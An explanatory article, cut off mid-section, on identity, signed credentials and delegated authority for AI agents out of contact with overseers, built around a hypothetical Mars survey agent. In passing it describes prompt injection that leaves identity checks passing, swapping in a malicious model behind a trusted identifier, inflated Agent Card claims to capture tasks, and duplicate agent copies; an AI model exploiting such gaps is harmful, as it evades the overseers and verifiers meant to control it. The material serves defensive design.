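# Identity and delegated authority for AI agents that cannot reach their overseers

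## Agents that work out of contact, and what others must check about them

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose its next action and then carries that action out, for example by calling other software, steering a machine or handing a task to another agent. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, South (2025) distinguishes agents from ordinary software by when the decision is made. An agent decides what to do while the model is running, whereas ordinary software follows rules that its programmers wrote beforehand. Most agents act for a person or organization, called the principal, that has given them some authority. Anyone who deals with such an agent needs a way to check that authority before granting access or accepting an instruction.

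Such checks usually depend on a live connection. A company that doubts a request can query the server that granted the permission, or send a prompt to the customer's phone. Neither method gets an answer in time when the agent is on a spacecraft, an underwater vehicle, a drone that has lost its radio link, or a network cut off by damage or jamming. The agent's overseers cannot step in, but the machines and companies around it must still decide whether to deal with it. Engineers have decades of experience with parts of this problem, especially networking in space. Most proposals specifically for AI agents date from 2025 and 2026, and most are preprints or prototypes.

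### Delays, gaps and blackouts

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, but they still take minutes to cross the roughly 55 to 400 million kilometers between Earth and Mars. *KeySpace* (Smailes, Köhler and colleagues, 2024), a simulation study of cryptographic keys in space networks, illustrates an interplanetary network with one-way delays of 3 to 22 minutes, so a question and its answer take 6 to 44 minutes. At the greatest distance, a supervisor watching a rover approach a ledge sees where it was 22 minutes ago, and her order to stop takes another 22 minutes to arrive.

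The link is also intermittent, because relay satellites pass behind the planet and ground antennas turn away as the Earth rotates. In the same illustration, the gap between connections is 41 minutes. Since orbits are predictable, operators know each contact window (the period when a link is available) long before it opens.

Roughly every 26 months the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, an alignment called solar conjunction. Hot, ionized gas from the Sun's outer atmosphere can then corrupt radio signals, so NASA stops sending commands to Mars. *NASA's Mars Fleet Will Still Conduct Science While Lying Low* (2023), from JPL, the NASA laboratory that runs the Mars rovers, announced a two-week pause from November 11 to 25. Pauses last about two weeks, though the length varies. JPL's *What's Mars Solar Conjunction, and Why Does It Matter?* (2019) gave ten days for that year's "command moratorium",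 while a post by the Curiosity rover team, reprinted by Mars Daily (2025), dated the latest conjunction from December 27 to January 20.

For most of a conjunction, people on Earth can see roughly how a machine is doing but cannot tell it to stop. During the 2023 pause, the rovers could send basic health updates home for most of the period and went completely quiet for only two days, according to Proto Thema's *NASA can't talk to its Mars robots for two weeks* (2023). Not sending commands is partly a choice, since some might well get through. JPL's Roy Gladden explained in 2019 that engineers fear a spacecraft could act on a corrupted one.

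Operators instead shrink the task. In 2021, NASA engineers sent the Mars spacecraft a list of simple commands before the pause. Before the latest conjunction, the team limited Curiosity to very few activities to keep it safe and left background observations running (NASA, 2025). Contact resumed on schedule, and NASA's *Curiosity Blog, Sols 4788-4797* (2026) shows the rover photographing its drill site on January 25. Other losses of contact are unscheduled. In December 2025, a NASA team was trying to recover the orbiter MAVEN before the conjunction cut off communication, according to Mars Daily.

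On Earth, where distances are short, agents lose contact for other reasons. A drone loses its control link when it flies behind a hill, leaves radio range or meets a jammer. Seawater absorbs most radio signals within a short distance, so underwater vehicles communicate by sound, which travels at about 1.5 kilometers a second and carries little data. Military planners have to assume that an adversary will jam their networks, and jamming can take little power. Smailes and colleagues cite work on the standard format for spacecraft commands in which a jamming signal about 12 decibels weaker than the genuine one, or a sixteenth of its power, caused a 50 percent error rate.

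In network engineering, a partition is any period when parts of a network cannot exchange messages. Whether anyone knows when the partition will end matters a good deal for the checks in this section. The operator of a Mars orbiter usually knows the time of the next contact to the minute. The pilot of a jammed drone doesn't know when contact will return, so a rule such as "wait until you can ask" may leave the drone waiting until its battery runs out.

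### AI already at work out of contact

Machines already make some decisions under these conditions, within narrow bounds. Wang (2025), in the survey *Space AI*, points to the rovers Curiosity and Perseverance, which use machine vision, assess hazards on board and navigate rough ground on their own, because a driver on Earth would see the result of each turn far too late. In Earth orbit, where crowding is more of a problem than delay, large satellite constellations such as Starlink increasingly rely on automated systems to assess close approaches and avoid collisions.

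Neither example quite matches the agents discussed in the literature on agent identity. South largely limits the term "agent" to software that uses language models to interact with outside resources, and most such software runs in well-connected data centers. The agents that prompted the new identity proposals therefore have little record of working out of contact. The machines that do have a long record run narrower software, so evidence about them applies only partly to the newer agents, and vice versa.

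Shared ownership adds to the difficulty. Smailes and colleagues note that many satellite operators load secret keys onto the spacecraft before launch and use them to protect its communications. This is simple and works tolerably well while one organization controls both ends of the link. It scales badly once several organizations share satellites, and it gives a relay owner no obvious way to judge another organization's unfamiliar agent.

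### Networks that store and forward

A router on the ordinary internet passes on each packet of data at once or, if it cannot, deletes it. In a store-and-forward network, the router (or "node") keeps the data until a link opens. *Building the Solar System Internet using Disruption Tolerant Networking* (Wyatt, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025) describes NASA's version, which uses a standard called the Bundle Protocol to pack data into units called bundles. A bundle from a Mars rover might wait on an orbiter until Earth comes into view, travel to a ground antenna, and wait again there.

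The International Space Station has used this technology since 2016 to manage data from experiments, though only on its servers and not in the radio links. PACE, an Earth-observing satellite, adopted it for engineering data in 2024 and had sent more than 26 million bundles by the time Wyatt and colleagues wrote, with a 100 percent success rate. NASA's Deep Space Network, the antennas that serve distant missions, offers it as a regular service. Wyatt and colleagues also describe concepts in which rovers explore lava tubes or drive beyond radio range and pass on their data when they come back.

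A message on the internet normally arrives within a second of being sent, so its arrival is decent evidence that the sender still stands behind it. A bundle is weaker evidence because it may have spent hours in storage, and the sender may have reconsidered since. Long connections raise a similar difficulty. Two computers usually begin a secure connection with a handshake, an exchange of messages in which they prove who they are. Between Earth and Mars, each round trip takes up to 44 minutes, so IETF's *Security considerations for space settings*, slides from a body that sets internet standards, lists long-lasting sessions as a goal, to avoid repeating the handshake. But the longer a session lasts, the more time has passed since the computers proved who they were.

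### Keys, signatures and certificates

Three cryptographic tools make it possible to check a message without contacting its author.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a hash, a short string of fixed length, most commonly 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and any change to the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash, so the hash works as a fingerprint of the file.

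A key pair consists of two mathematically related numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. To sign a message *m*, the owner computes its hash H(*m*) and combines the result with the private key:

*s* = Sign(private key, H(*m*))

The string *s* is the digital signature. Anyone who holds the message, the signature and the public key can run the matching test,

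Verify(public key, H(*m*), *s*) → accept or reject

and "accept" means that somebody with the private key signed exactly this message. A corrupted command would fail the test. (That helps against the danger that worries NASA's engineers at conjunction, but it does not get the command through.) Signatures are also small: with RSA-2048, the method that Smailes and colleagues assume in their simulations, one takes 256 bytes. The whole test runs on the verifier's own computer.

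A public key is a long number that doesn't identify its holder, so a certificate connects it to a name. An organization called a certificate authority checks who holds the key and signs a certificate saying so. A verifier stores the public key of one root authority in advance. The root signs certificates for lower authorities, which sign certificates for users. By following these signatures up to the root, the verifier can accept a stranger whose key it has never seen. Nearly all secure websites depend on this arrangement. A certificate is one kind of credential, which is a signed statement about an agent, such as who operates it or what it may do.

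Digital signatures have two limits that stronger cryptography does not remove. A signature shows only that someone used a particular key, so a thief who copies the key can produce signatures that pass the same checks as the owner's. And a signature that passes today will still pass next year, even if the signer has changed their mind by then.

### Four questions for a verifier

Every arrangement of this kind has four roles. The *principal* is the person or organization the agent acts for. The *issuer* signs credentials and can withdraw them, the *agent* presents them, and the *verifier* checks them before granting access or accepting an instruction. One party may fill several roles. For example, a company that runs its own agents is often both principal and issuer.

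South reduces the verifier's task to one question, whether this agent may perform this action for this party at this time. The verifier can split that into four smaller questions: which agent is this, who authorized it, what did they authorize it to do, and is that authorization still valid?

Others must check which agent they are dealing with, and a certificate for the computer is not enough to establish this. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026), a preprint on networks in which agents are participants in their own right, notes that several agents may share one device and that one agent may use several devices and connections at the same time. An agent therefore needs an identity separate from that of its hardware.

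Asking who authorized an agent matters because many agents today use their user's login. *AI Identity* (2026), a preprint that reviews standards for agents, argues that common login systems assume things about human users that aren't true of agents. Without changes, these systems push developers either to let the agent reuse the user's own token or to give it a broad, permanent key. In both cases accountability is lost because the service cannot tell the user's actions from the agent's. As a remedy, the preprint describes a token with separate fields for the user and the agent, so that a service can identify both.

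The limits on an agent's authority may be quite detailed. *Agentic Communication Networks* lists limits by capability, task, time, location, resource and administrative domain. *NostrAgent* (2026), a preprint that proposes an identity system without a central server, adds a limit on how many times agents may pass the authority along. Passing authority along is called delegation, and the usual rule for it is attenuation, which means that a party may hand over less authority than it holds but never more.

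A verifier can check all of this from signed documents without contacting anyone, provided that it holds the right root keys and that nobody has stolen a private key. But a document signed last week cannot show whether the authority *still holds*, because the issuer may have changed its mind since then.

### How an ordinary login handles withdrawal

OAuth, the standard behind most buttons that let one app use an account held with another company, shows how connected systems deal with this. Suppose a traveler wants a trip-planning app to read her calendar. The app sends her browser to the calendar company's authorization server, where she logs in and agrees that the app may read her calendar but not change it. The server then issues an access token, a string of characters that represents this permission, and the app attaches the token to every request it sends to the calendar service. The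 traveler is the principal, the authorization server is the issuer, the calendar service is the verifier, and the app has the role an AI agent would have.

A week later she withdraws the permission. There are two common ways to make the withdrawal take effect. The calendar service can check with the authorization server whenever it receives a token, and refuse the request if the token has been withdrawn. This stops the app almost at once, but it needs a connection for every request. Or the service can accept any properly signed token until it expires, and the issuer keeps that time short, often an hour or less. When the token expires, the app has to ask the authorization server for a new one, and the server refuses. This method needs a connection only now and then, but a withdrawn token keeps working until it expires.

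Most proposals for AI agents reuse these two methods. *AIP* (2026), a preprint on verifiable delegation between agents, relies on tokens that last under an hour and leaves full revocation (the withdrawal of a credential before it expires) to a later version. Its tests ran on a single machine, so no real network connected the parties. In *NostrAgent*, an operator withdraws a grant by publishing a replacement marked "revoked" on several public servers. A verifier following the chain of grants stops when it finds the replacement. This design has no central server, but the verifier must still reach a server that holds the replacement. *AI Identity* describes another method, which sends a consent request to the user's own device and issues the token once she approves, so it assumes that she is available to respond.

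South concedes that the current version of OAuth works well inside one organization's systems while the user and the agent are active together, but may fall short when an agent crosses between organizations, works with a high degree of autonomy or carries on after the user has left. An agent at Mars would do all three.

### A survey agent at Mars

In a hypothetical mission, space agency A operates a survey agent at Mars that maps buried ice. The agent runs on a lander and reaches Earth only through a relay satellite owned by company B, from which A has bought a fixed amount of relay service. To cover more ground, the survey agent sends out two sub-agents, each controlling a small rover. It delegates part of its own authority to each sub-agent, allowing it to drive within a marked area, take images and send data through B's relay.

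Agency A is the principal, and it is also the issuer because its mission control signs the credentials. B's relay is the most important verifier, because it must decide whose data to carry. B's engineers loaded the public key of A's certificate authority onto the relay before launch. The survey agent both holds authority from A and makes smaller grants of authority to its sub-agents.

A signal between Earth and Mars takes 3 to 22 minutes. The link between Earth and the relay drops for 41 minutes at a time. That figure comes from the example network in *KeySpace*, not from measurements of a real orbiter. Around each solar conjunction, nobody on Earth sends commands for two weeks.

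Neither of the two methods from the calendar login works as well over this distance. When the planets are far apart, a live query from the relay to agency A takes 44 minutes, or 85 if the link has just dropped, assuming the link is up again when the answer comes back. A one-hour token has 38 minutes left after its 22-minute transit. If it reaches the relay just as a contact ends, it expires three minutes before the next contact begins. A could issue two-hour tokens, which would be enough in normal weeks. But a token would have to last 336 hours to cover a conjunction, and a withdrawal would have no effect on it during that time.

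Suppose that on the first day of the blackout, the limited health data still reaching Earth show that one of the two sub-agents is faulty, and agency A revokes its authority. Two days later, that sub-agent asks B's relay to carry a large batch of data. Its signature is valid, its chain of credentials leads through the survey agent to A, and the request is within its limits. The relay cannot distinguish this revoked grant from the other sub-agent's grant, which is still in force. If B's engineers have set the relay to fail closed, meaning that it refuses any grant it cannot confirm, both rovers lose their link for two weeks at every conjunction, even when they are healthy. If the engineers have set it to accept such grants, the faulty sub-agent keeps its access until its credential expires or commands resume.

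## Identity: which agent this is, and whether it is still the same one

B's relay has to identify the agent making a request before it can determine what that agent may do. An agent's identity is whatever lets a verifier tell that agent from all others and recognize it when it returns. Passports and fingerprints work tolerably well for people because each person has one body, which lasts from one day to the next and can't be copied. Software has no equivalent, so an operator can copy an agent, restart it on another machine or replace its model overnight, and the result will still have the old name.

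### What "the same agent" may refer to

Suppose the survey agent contacts the relay on Monday and again on Friday. Whether the same agent contacted it both times depends on what B's engineers mean by "agent".

| What "the agent" refers to | At Mars | Usual evidence | What can change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key | The private key on the lander | A signature | The program using the key |
| A running instance | The process now active on the lander's computer | A certificate issued to that process | The instructions it is following |
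| A model version | The file of weights, the numbers a model learns in training | A hash of the file | The prompt and tools around the model |
| A deployment | The model together with its prompt, tools and settings | A hash of the configuration | Its memory of past work |
| An accountable operator | Agency A | A certificate or registry entry naming A | Which of A's agents is acting |

*AI Identity* similarly distinguishes the model, the configured agent and the running process. Two deployments of the same weights share one identity as a model, even if they behave quite differently, and a single deployment may run as thousands of processes at once. The survey finds most of the weaknesses at the deployment level, where an attacker can insert instructions into the prompt, steal credentials or misuse tools without altering the model.

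Behavior may belong on the list too. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026, preprint) proposes a four-layer identity: a hash of the model, a record of the agent's performance over time, a cryptographic key, and a link to a responsible human. It includes the performance record because an operator could register a valid identifier, build a good reputation under it, and then secretly swap in a malicious model. The key and the hash on file would stay the same. But comparing behavior requires a steady supply of observations, and a relay that carries one batch of data every few days offers few.

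### Why a proven identity settles so little

An agent may prove who it is and still have no right to what it asks for. *Self-Certifying Identity and Capability-Based Delegation for Autonomous AI Agents* (Duda, Korczynski and colleagues, 2026), an early draft submitted to the IETF, separates the question "Who is this agent?" from the question of why anyone should accept its actions. In its scheme, keys establish the agent's identity, while the reason to accept its actions comes from the companies and institutions that stand behind it, which a verifier may already know by name. B's relay might verify that a request comes from one of A's rovers but have no evidence that A bought relay time for it. A separate credential for the delegation has to provide that evidence.

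It is harder still to establish that an agent is behaving well. An agent that reads outside text may follow instructions hidden in it, an attack called prompt injection. Its key, certificate and model are unchanged, so it still passes every identity check. *AI Identity* says that current mechanisms authenticate the "container" of an identity, such as a token or certificate, but not its "content", meaning the model, the prompt and the intent behind the next action.

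Proving an agent's identity also does not make its other statements true. In Google's A2A protocol, which agents use to find and call one another, each agent publishes an "Agent Card" listing its skills, but no outside party confirms the list. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a security analysis in which a malicious agent could attract most of the tasks in a system by overstating its abilities on its card, without breaking authentication.

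### A certificate from an authority the verifier already knows

The oldest way to check identity offline relies on the certificates described earlier. At Mars it would go as follows.

1. Before launch, B's engineers store the public key of A's root authority on the relay.
2. The survey agent sends the relay its own certificate, along with those of any authorities between it and the root.
3. The relay checks each signature in turn up to the stored root key, and compares the dates on the certificates with its own clock.
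4. The relay sends a nonce, a random number that it has never sent before. The agent signs the nonce, and the relay tests the signature against the public key in the agent's certificate.

The nonce is needed because certificates are public. Anyone who has listened to the link could send a copy of the agent's certificate, but only a holder of the private key can sign a newly generated number. The check takes place on the relay or between the relay and the lander below it, so the distance to Earth does not affect it. The relay needs Earth only to obtain a root key it lacks or to find out whether A has withdrawn the certificate.

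In data centers, agents often receive such certificates from SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running programs, and its companion software SPIRE. Before issuing a certificate, SPIRE checks properties of the requesting process, such as its user account and the hash of its software package, so a rogue program on the same machine can't get another program's identity just by requesting it. Ramil and colleagues point out that this identifies which machine or package is running, but not which model weights are. The certificates are also short-lived, so an isolated lander would need an issuing server on board to renew them, and the relay would have to trust whatever that server signed.

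### An identifier computed from the agent's own key

A self-certifying identifier removes the authority from the check. The agent generates a key pair and computes its own name from the public key. In the draft by Duda and colleagues, the formula for a public key *P* is

identifier = context || base32(ripemd160(sha256(*P*)))

where || means "followed by". SHA-256 and RIPEMD-160 are hash functions, and applying one after the other reduces the key to 160 bits. Base32 writes those bits as 32 letters and digits. The context is a short code for the type and size of the key.

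To check the name, a verifier takes the public key that the agent presents, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the name. It then sends a nonce for the agent to sign, as with a certificate. An impostor would need a different key pair whose public key gives the same 160-bit hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find one. The verifier can do these checks without a root key, a registry or a connection.

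However, the identifier shows only that the agent on the line controls a certain key. Any laptop can generate a million such identifiers in an afternoon, and none of them shows who owns it. Duda and colleagues therefore add a shared store where agents that meet for the first time can look up one another's current keys, providers and other details. They suggest building it on DNS, the internet's directory of names, with signed entries, or on IPFS, a distributed file system. An agent can give the relay its public key directly, so the relay wouldn't need the lookup to get the key. But to learn that the key belongs to agency A, the relay would need either a connection or a signed entry stored on it beforehand.

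Replacing a key also causes a problem if the agent's name is computed from it, because the name changes with the key. Others will not recognize an agent that gets a new key during a blackout unless it can show a statement, signed with the old key, that identifies the new one.

### Decentralized identifiers and verifiable credentials

A decentralized identifier, or DID, is an identifier that its owner creates without applying to a central provider. It leads to a short document listing the owner's current public keys. An agent can replace its key without changing its identifier, because only the document changes. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes specifications for both DIDs and verifiable credentials, which are credentials written in a standard format.

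AgentDID, built by Xu and colleagues, applies these standards to agents. The person or company that controls an agent generates its keys and registers its DID on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers. An issuer checks claims about the agent, such as its permissions or capabilities, and signs them as credentials, which the agent carries. When one agent verifies another, it sends a nonce, a value used only once. The other agent signs its credential together with the nonce, so nobody can replay that signed presentation in response to a later request.

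Some of these steps work offline and others don't:

- The credential travels with the agent, and the verifier generates the nonce itself.
- The issuer's public key is needed to check the credential, but the verifier can store it long in advance.
- Fetching the latest version of the agent's DID document takes a connection to the blockchain. A verifier can keep a copy, which will be wrong if the agent's key has changed since.
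- The same goes for any public list of withdrawn credentials.

Xu and colleagues also check an agent's current state when it makes contact. A credential issued last month may list a skill that the agent has since lost, so their protocol challenges the agent to give evidence of its present context and workload. This is useful for agents out of contact, because the challenge passes directly between the two agents and nobody on Earth needs to answer. On Sepolia, a test network for the Ethereum blockchain, delays stayed within seconds and each operation's fees stayed below one US dollar, but the relay would have no live connection to such a network. The security analysis also assumes that controllers and issuers act correctly.

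The two proposals disagree about where to keep the records. Duda and colleagues consider blockchains a poor fit for short-lived agents because the entries are permanent, and they prefer stores whose entries owners can easily change. The choice makes little difference to a verifier that is cut off, since either way it has a copy that was correct at the last contact.

### Drones overhead and observers without internet

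A version of this problem already arises with drones. Aviation authorities in the United States and the European Union require many drones to broadcast an identifier and their position by radio while they fly, under a system called Remote ID. A police officer can pick up the signal on a phone, but without mobile coverage she has only what the drone transmits and what her phone has stored.

In its simplest form, the broadcast is an unsupported claim, because anyone with a suitable transmitter can send another drone's serial number. The IETF set up a working group on the Drone Remote Identification Protocol (DRIP) to make such identifiers trustworthy. *Drone Remote Identification Protocol (DRIP) Requirements and Terminology* (Card, Wiethuechter and colleagues, 2022) sets out what solutions must achieve, and an architecture document followed in 2023. *DRIP Entity Tag (DET) for Unmanned Aircraft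 System Remote ID (UAS RID)* (Moskowitz, Card and colleagues, 2023) defines the identifier, which has the form of an internet address and combines two of the methods above. One part depends on the drone's public key, so an observer can check that the identifier and key match, and another part identifies the drone's registry.

If the drone broadcasts its public key and signs its messages, the officer's phone can confirm offline that the sender controls the key behind the tag. The phone would normally query a registry over the internet to check whether it vouches for the tag, but it can check this offline too if the drone also transmits the registry's signed endorsement and the phone already holds the registry's key. The officer can look up the owner's name and address when the phone is back in coverage.

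The tag has been a proposed IETF standard since March 2023, but Remote ID also works without it, so drones in service don't have to carry one. The tag identifies an aircraft, so it can stay the same even if the owner replaces the software that flies it.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation is hardware-signed evidence of which software a machine is running. It is the main way to connect a key with the program using it. One common design uses a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module. As the computer starts, each piece of software computes the hash of the next one before running it, and the chip records these hashes in a form that later software cannot rewrite. On request, the chip signs the record with a private key that never leaves the chip. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with those it expects.

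A trusted execution environment goes further by running the program in a part of the processor that the rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot access. It too can produce signed evidence of the code inside. B's relay could check either kind of evidence offline if it had the hardware maker's public key and a list of hashes that agency A had approved.

The evidence must also be fresh. Otherwise, an attacker could record a good report on Monday, tamper with the software on Tuesday, and pass the check on Wednesday by sending Monday's report. Engineers usually prevent this in one of three ways, and a long delay affects each differently.

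The verifier can send a random number, called a *nonce*, which the hardware includes in the signed report, so the report must be newer than the request. This requires one round trip, which takes a fraction of a second between the relay and the lander but 44 minutes from Earth at the greatest distance. At that distance, the report is already 22 minutes old when it reaches Earth.

A *timestamp* needs no request. The machine adds the time to its report, and the verifier decides the maximum age it will accept. This suits a slow one-way link, provided both clocks agree and nobody can set the machine's clock back.

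An *epoch* marker is a new random value that a trusted sender broadcasts at intervals, for example every hour. Each machine includes the latest value in its reports, so a report with today's marker cannot date from yesterday. The machines don't need accurate clocks, but they must keep receiving markers. If the sender were on Earth, no new markers would arrive during a two-week blackout, and a report made on the second day would carry the same marker as one made on the twelfth.

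Even a fresh report shows only what software the machine loaded. In the earlier example, agency A revoked a faulty sub-agent's authority, but the news could not reach the relay. The sub-agent could pass attestation every hour for the rest of the blackout, because the software on the rover was what A had approved. An agent that has fallen for a prompt injection could pass too. *AI Identity* notes that a trusted execution environment will run whatever code it receives. Many agents won't have the hardware for attestation, and Ramil and colleagues leave it out so that their design works on as many machines as possible.

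### Backups, copies, stolen keys and updates

Each method works well enough for an agent that stays on one machine with one model. Four more complicated situations at Mars show where the methods fail.

On the third day of the blackout, the lander's computer fails and restores the survey agent from last week's backup. The key, model and configuration all match, but the agent has lost a week of memory. It may not know that it has used up half its relay allowance, or that A told it on Thursday to stay away from a certain slope. An identity based on keys or hashes treats it as the same agent, which may be the wrong answer for questions about its past conduct. One remedy is a hardware counter that can only go up and isn't part of the backup. The agent includes the count in its signed messages, and the relay rejects any message with a count below the last one it received. This catches old messages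 and records but doesn't restore the agent's memory.

Copies cause a different problem. Suppose that A loses contact with the lander, concludes that it is dead and starts a replacement on a second lander, using the same credentials. The first lander was only cut off, so two survey agents are now running, one on each side of a partition. Every verifier sees a single agent with valid credentials, and nobody can detect the duplicate until the two sides compare records. *AI Identity* warns that somebody could deliberately run hundreds of copies under one credential to swing a vote or inflate a reputation among agents. Giving each copy its own key, locked into its own hardware, would let verifiers tell the copies apart, but they still wouldn't know which one A now wants to act on its behalf. A could avoid that question by letting the first agent's credentials expire before starting the second,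 but this would leave a gap in the survey.

A stolen private key defeats nearly everything described so far. The thief can sign the relay's nonce, and a self-certifying identifier will match the thief's copy of the key just as it matches the agent's. Requiring a fresh signature with each request protects against a stolen token, but not against a stolen key. Hardware that never releases the key helps more, since the thief must then control the machine itself. Requiring the agent to pass attestation with the same hardware that holds its key also helps, because a thief on another computer would fail. Without these protections, the relay will accept the thief until A notices the theft and can tell the relay.

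A model update produces the opposite error, in which an honest agent fails the check. Suppose A uploads a new model before the blackout and the survey agent installs it a week later. If the relay checks only the key, it accepts the updated agent, but would also accept any other model put in its place. If the relay requires the old hash, it rejects the honest agent until contact resumes. *AI Identity* describes a framework that writes a hash of the model and its software version into the agent's DID document, so that any modification invalidates the identity. This is reasonable where an issuer can approve the new version the same day. To have a planned update accepted at Mars, A would have to sign a statement before the blackout that the new hash also counts as the survey agent, and store it on the relay.

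### Agents that modify themselves

Some experimental agents rewrite their own code, so nobody can sign the hash of the next version in advance. The preprint *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how to track such agents as they replace themselves, split and return to earlier versions.

Their main step is to separate an agent's files from its identity. They call the files and settings the "body" and summarize them in a hash, *m*. It covers eight items, among them the code, the choice of model, the rules for memory and the installed skills. Each version that receives authority of its own is a "generation", and its identifier is a second hash. Somewhat simplified, it is

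generation ID = H(population, root grant, *n*, parent, ancestors, *m*)

The population is the group of related agents, the root grant is the original authorization from outside, and the parent is the single earlier generation that gave this one its authority. The number *n* comes from a central ledger that never issues the same number twice. Two installations of identical files therefore share *m* but have different identifiers, which distinguish them where a hash of the files alone could not.

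The ledger then applies a different rule to each kind of change.

When a new generation of an agent replaces an old one, the ledger blocks the old generation and activates the new one in a single indivisible operation. If these were separate operations, a crash between them could leave both generations active.

In a *fork*, two or more children replace one generation, which loses its authority in the same operation. The children divide the parent's remaining authority. Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent that may spend 100 units and run in one place. It produces two successors, each acceptable alone. If each inherits the full grant, the pair can spend 200 units and run in two places, which nobody approved.

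Rolling an agent back to an old body creates a new generation with a new number. This generation needs new evidence and a new authorization. The rollback does not restore units the agent has already spent or permissions that have been withdrawn.

An agent cannot approve its own successor. At least one approval must come from a party not controlled by whoever proposed the change, and multiple identities with the same controller count as one party.

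These rules would settle the backup case. If the ledger has since activated a successor, the restored agent's old number is no longer valid. Its spending is on record whether or not it remembers it. Zhu and Wang prove that the rules hold under ten assumptions, the most demanding of which is that every sensitive action passes through a gatekeeper that checks the ledger at that moment. They tested a prototype on 32 cases, 14 that it should allow and 18 that it should refuse, and it got all of them right. They also scored four simplified rules on the same cases. Refusing any agent whose hash had changed stopped all 18 violations but also blocked all 14 legitimate changes. Checking each successor separately against its parent's limits gave the right answer in 29 cases but missed the duplicated grant, among others. Because Zhu and Wang wrote both the cases and the rules, the perfect score mainly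 shows that the prototype follows its specification.

They also attached the prototype to two public systems for self-changing agents, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In both, the gatekeeper accepted a successor and then refused its predecessor. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, they made one scripted edit and did not run the system's full cycle of self-improvement. The prototype doesn't verify public-key signatures or check that a caller holds the right key, so it doesn't protect against a stolen key. A deployed version would need both checks.

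The ledger is the larger difficulty for an agent at Mars, because an action cannot go ahead when the gatekeeper cannot reach the ledger. Zhu and Wang consider this safe, and for money or weapons it probably is, but a ledger on Earth would stop both rovers for the whole blackout. A ledger on B's relay would keep working and could handle restarts and forks among the agents at Mars, though A could not send it new decisions until commands resumed. Running a ledger at both Earth and Mars would bring back the problem of copies, because each ledger might approve a different successor to the same agent.

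### Traceable identity and the state of the standards

Recent guidance on AI agents often includes a principle of traceable identity, under which people should be able to establish which agent did what, for whom, and with what authorization. It calls for each agent to have a unique, verifiable identifier and non-transferable credentials limited in scope and time. These are meant to let others check whom they are dealing with, let investigators later attribute an action to an agent, and let someone intervene when an agent malfunctions.

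Model developers should announce significant changes, such as further training, so that organizations running an agent know to have it attested again. Agent developers build the system that issues credentials, the organizations that run agents renew and retire them, and cloud companies tie them to a particular computing environment so that a stolen credential fails elsewhere. If an agent outlives the session in which a user authorized it, the organization needs a rule for whether its credentials expire, pass to someone else or require a new approval, and long blackouts make that rule unavoidable. Of the three purposes, intervention is mostly impossible during a loss of contact, but checking and attribution can continue because signatures and stored logs still work.

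Governments have started to write such requirements down. *AI Identity* reports that an October 2025 document from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency requires organizations to keep a registry of trusted agents and to authenticate them with verifiable credentials and short-lived tokens. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a concept paper on agent identity that names five areas of work but gives no guidance on implementation.

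No single technical standard covers an agent from registration to retirement. Of the ten standards, drafts and guidelines in the survey, only SPIFFE and the related WIMSE work are rated "available", and only for authentication. OAuth handles a single step of delegation well but not a chain of steps. SAML, an older login standard, fails because it assumes a person is using a browser. An IETF draft called AIMS would give each agent a credential that also names its owner, but its security section still read "TODO Security" when the survey appeared in April 2026.

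Five gaps remain, in the survey's account:

- No mechanism can verify an agent's intent, as the prompt injection case shows.
- Nobody can reliably trace authority through several delegations to the person who first gave it.
- Credentials do not prove that an agent is unique or that nobody has hijacked it.
- Organizations cannot see much of what their agents do. In a 2026 industry survey by the software company Gravitee, they reported 82 percent confidence in their ability to govern agents but actively monitored or secured only 47.1 percent of them.
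- The cost of all this checking across large fleets is unknown.

The third gap matters most for agents out of contact. Trusted hardware makes copying harder, but an attacker can still replicate the protected environment on other machines, and rate limits only slow the attacker down. The survey recommends research into tying each credential to one running instance and detecting replicas. Current practice is far from this. Only 21.9 percent of organizations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6 percent run them on shared keys, which make an agent indistinguishable from others using the same key even when the network is up.

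## Delegation: authority that can be checked without asking the issuer

At Mars, the survey agent has to carry evidence of what agency A allowed it to do, in a form that B's relay can check by itself.

### Impersonation and delegation

An agent that uses its principal's password or key impersonates the principal. In delegation, the agent acts under its own identity and presents proof that the principal gave it some authority.

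South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation recommends replacing impersonation with delegation "on behalf of" a user. This requires a token with separate fields for the user, usually labeled *sub*, and the agent, often labeled *act*. A service can copy both fields into its log.

Impersonation can do harm even without an attacker. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal on a physician's behalf. The portal treats the agent as if it had a physician's abilities and opens the whole patient record, including a video assessment. The agent can only read text, so it bases its diagnosis on the written notes and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the agent's credential had stated this limitation, the portal could have asked for a person to review the video.

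A borrowed key also gives the borrower all of its owner's authority. If A loaded mission control's key onto the lander, the survey agent could do whatever mission control can do, perhaps including commanding A's other spacecraft. To stop that one agent, A would have to replace the key everywhere it is used.

Tokens cannot easily distinguish some agents from their users. An agent that operates a web browser clicks and types as the user would, so it bypasses the permission checks that services apply to other software. Even where tokens work, the standards are incomplete. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how software can use one token to request another, for impersonation as well as delegation. But McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual draft, that the various kinds of OAuth token have no consistent way to represent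 the agent.

### What a third party must be able to verify

South and colleagues argue that anyone dealing with an agent should be able to verify that it is an AI agent, that it is acting for a specific human user, and that it has permission for the specific action. Their framework extends OpenID Connect, which adds user login to OAuth. It uses three credentials:

- A *user ID token* identifies the person. The company that manages the user's login, called an OpenID provider, signs it, just as it does for ordinary logins today.
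- An *agent ID token* describes the agent. It may contain only an identifier, or also the agent's capabilities, known limitations and relationships to other AI systems.
- A *delegation token*, signed by the user, connects the other two. It states what the agent may do, and it should also give an expiry time or an address where a service can check for withdrawal. It may summarize the agent's goal and say where the service should log the agent's actions.

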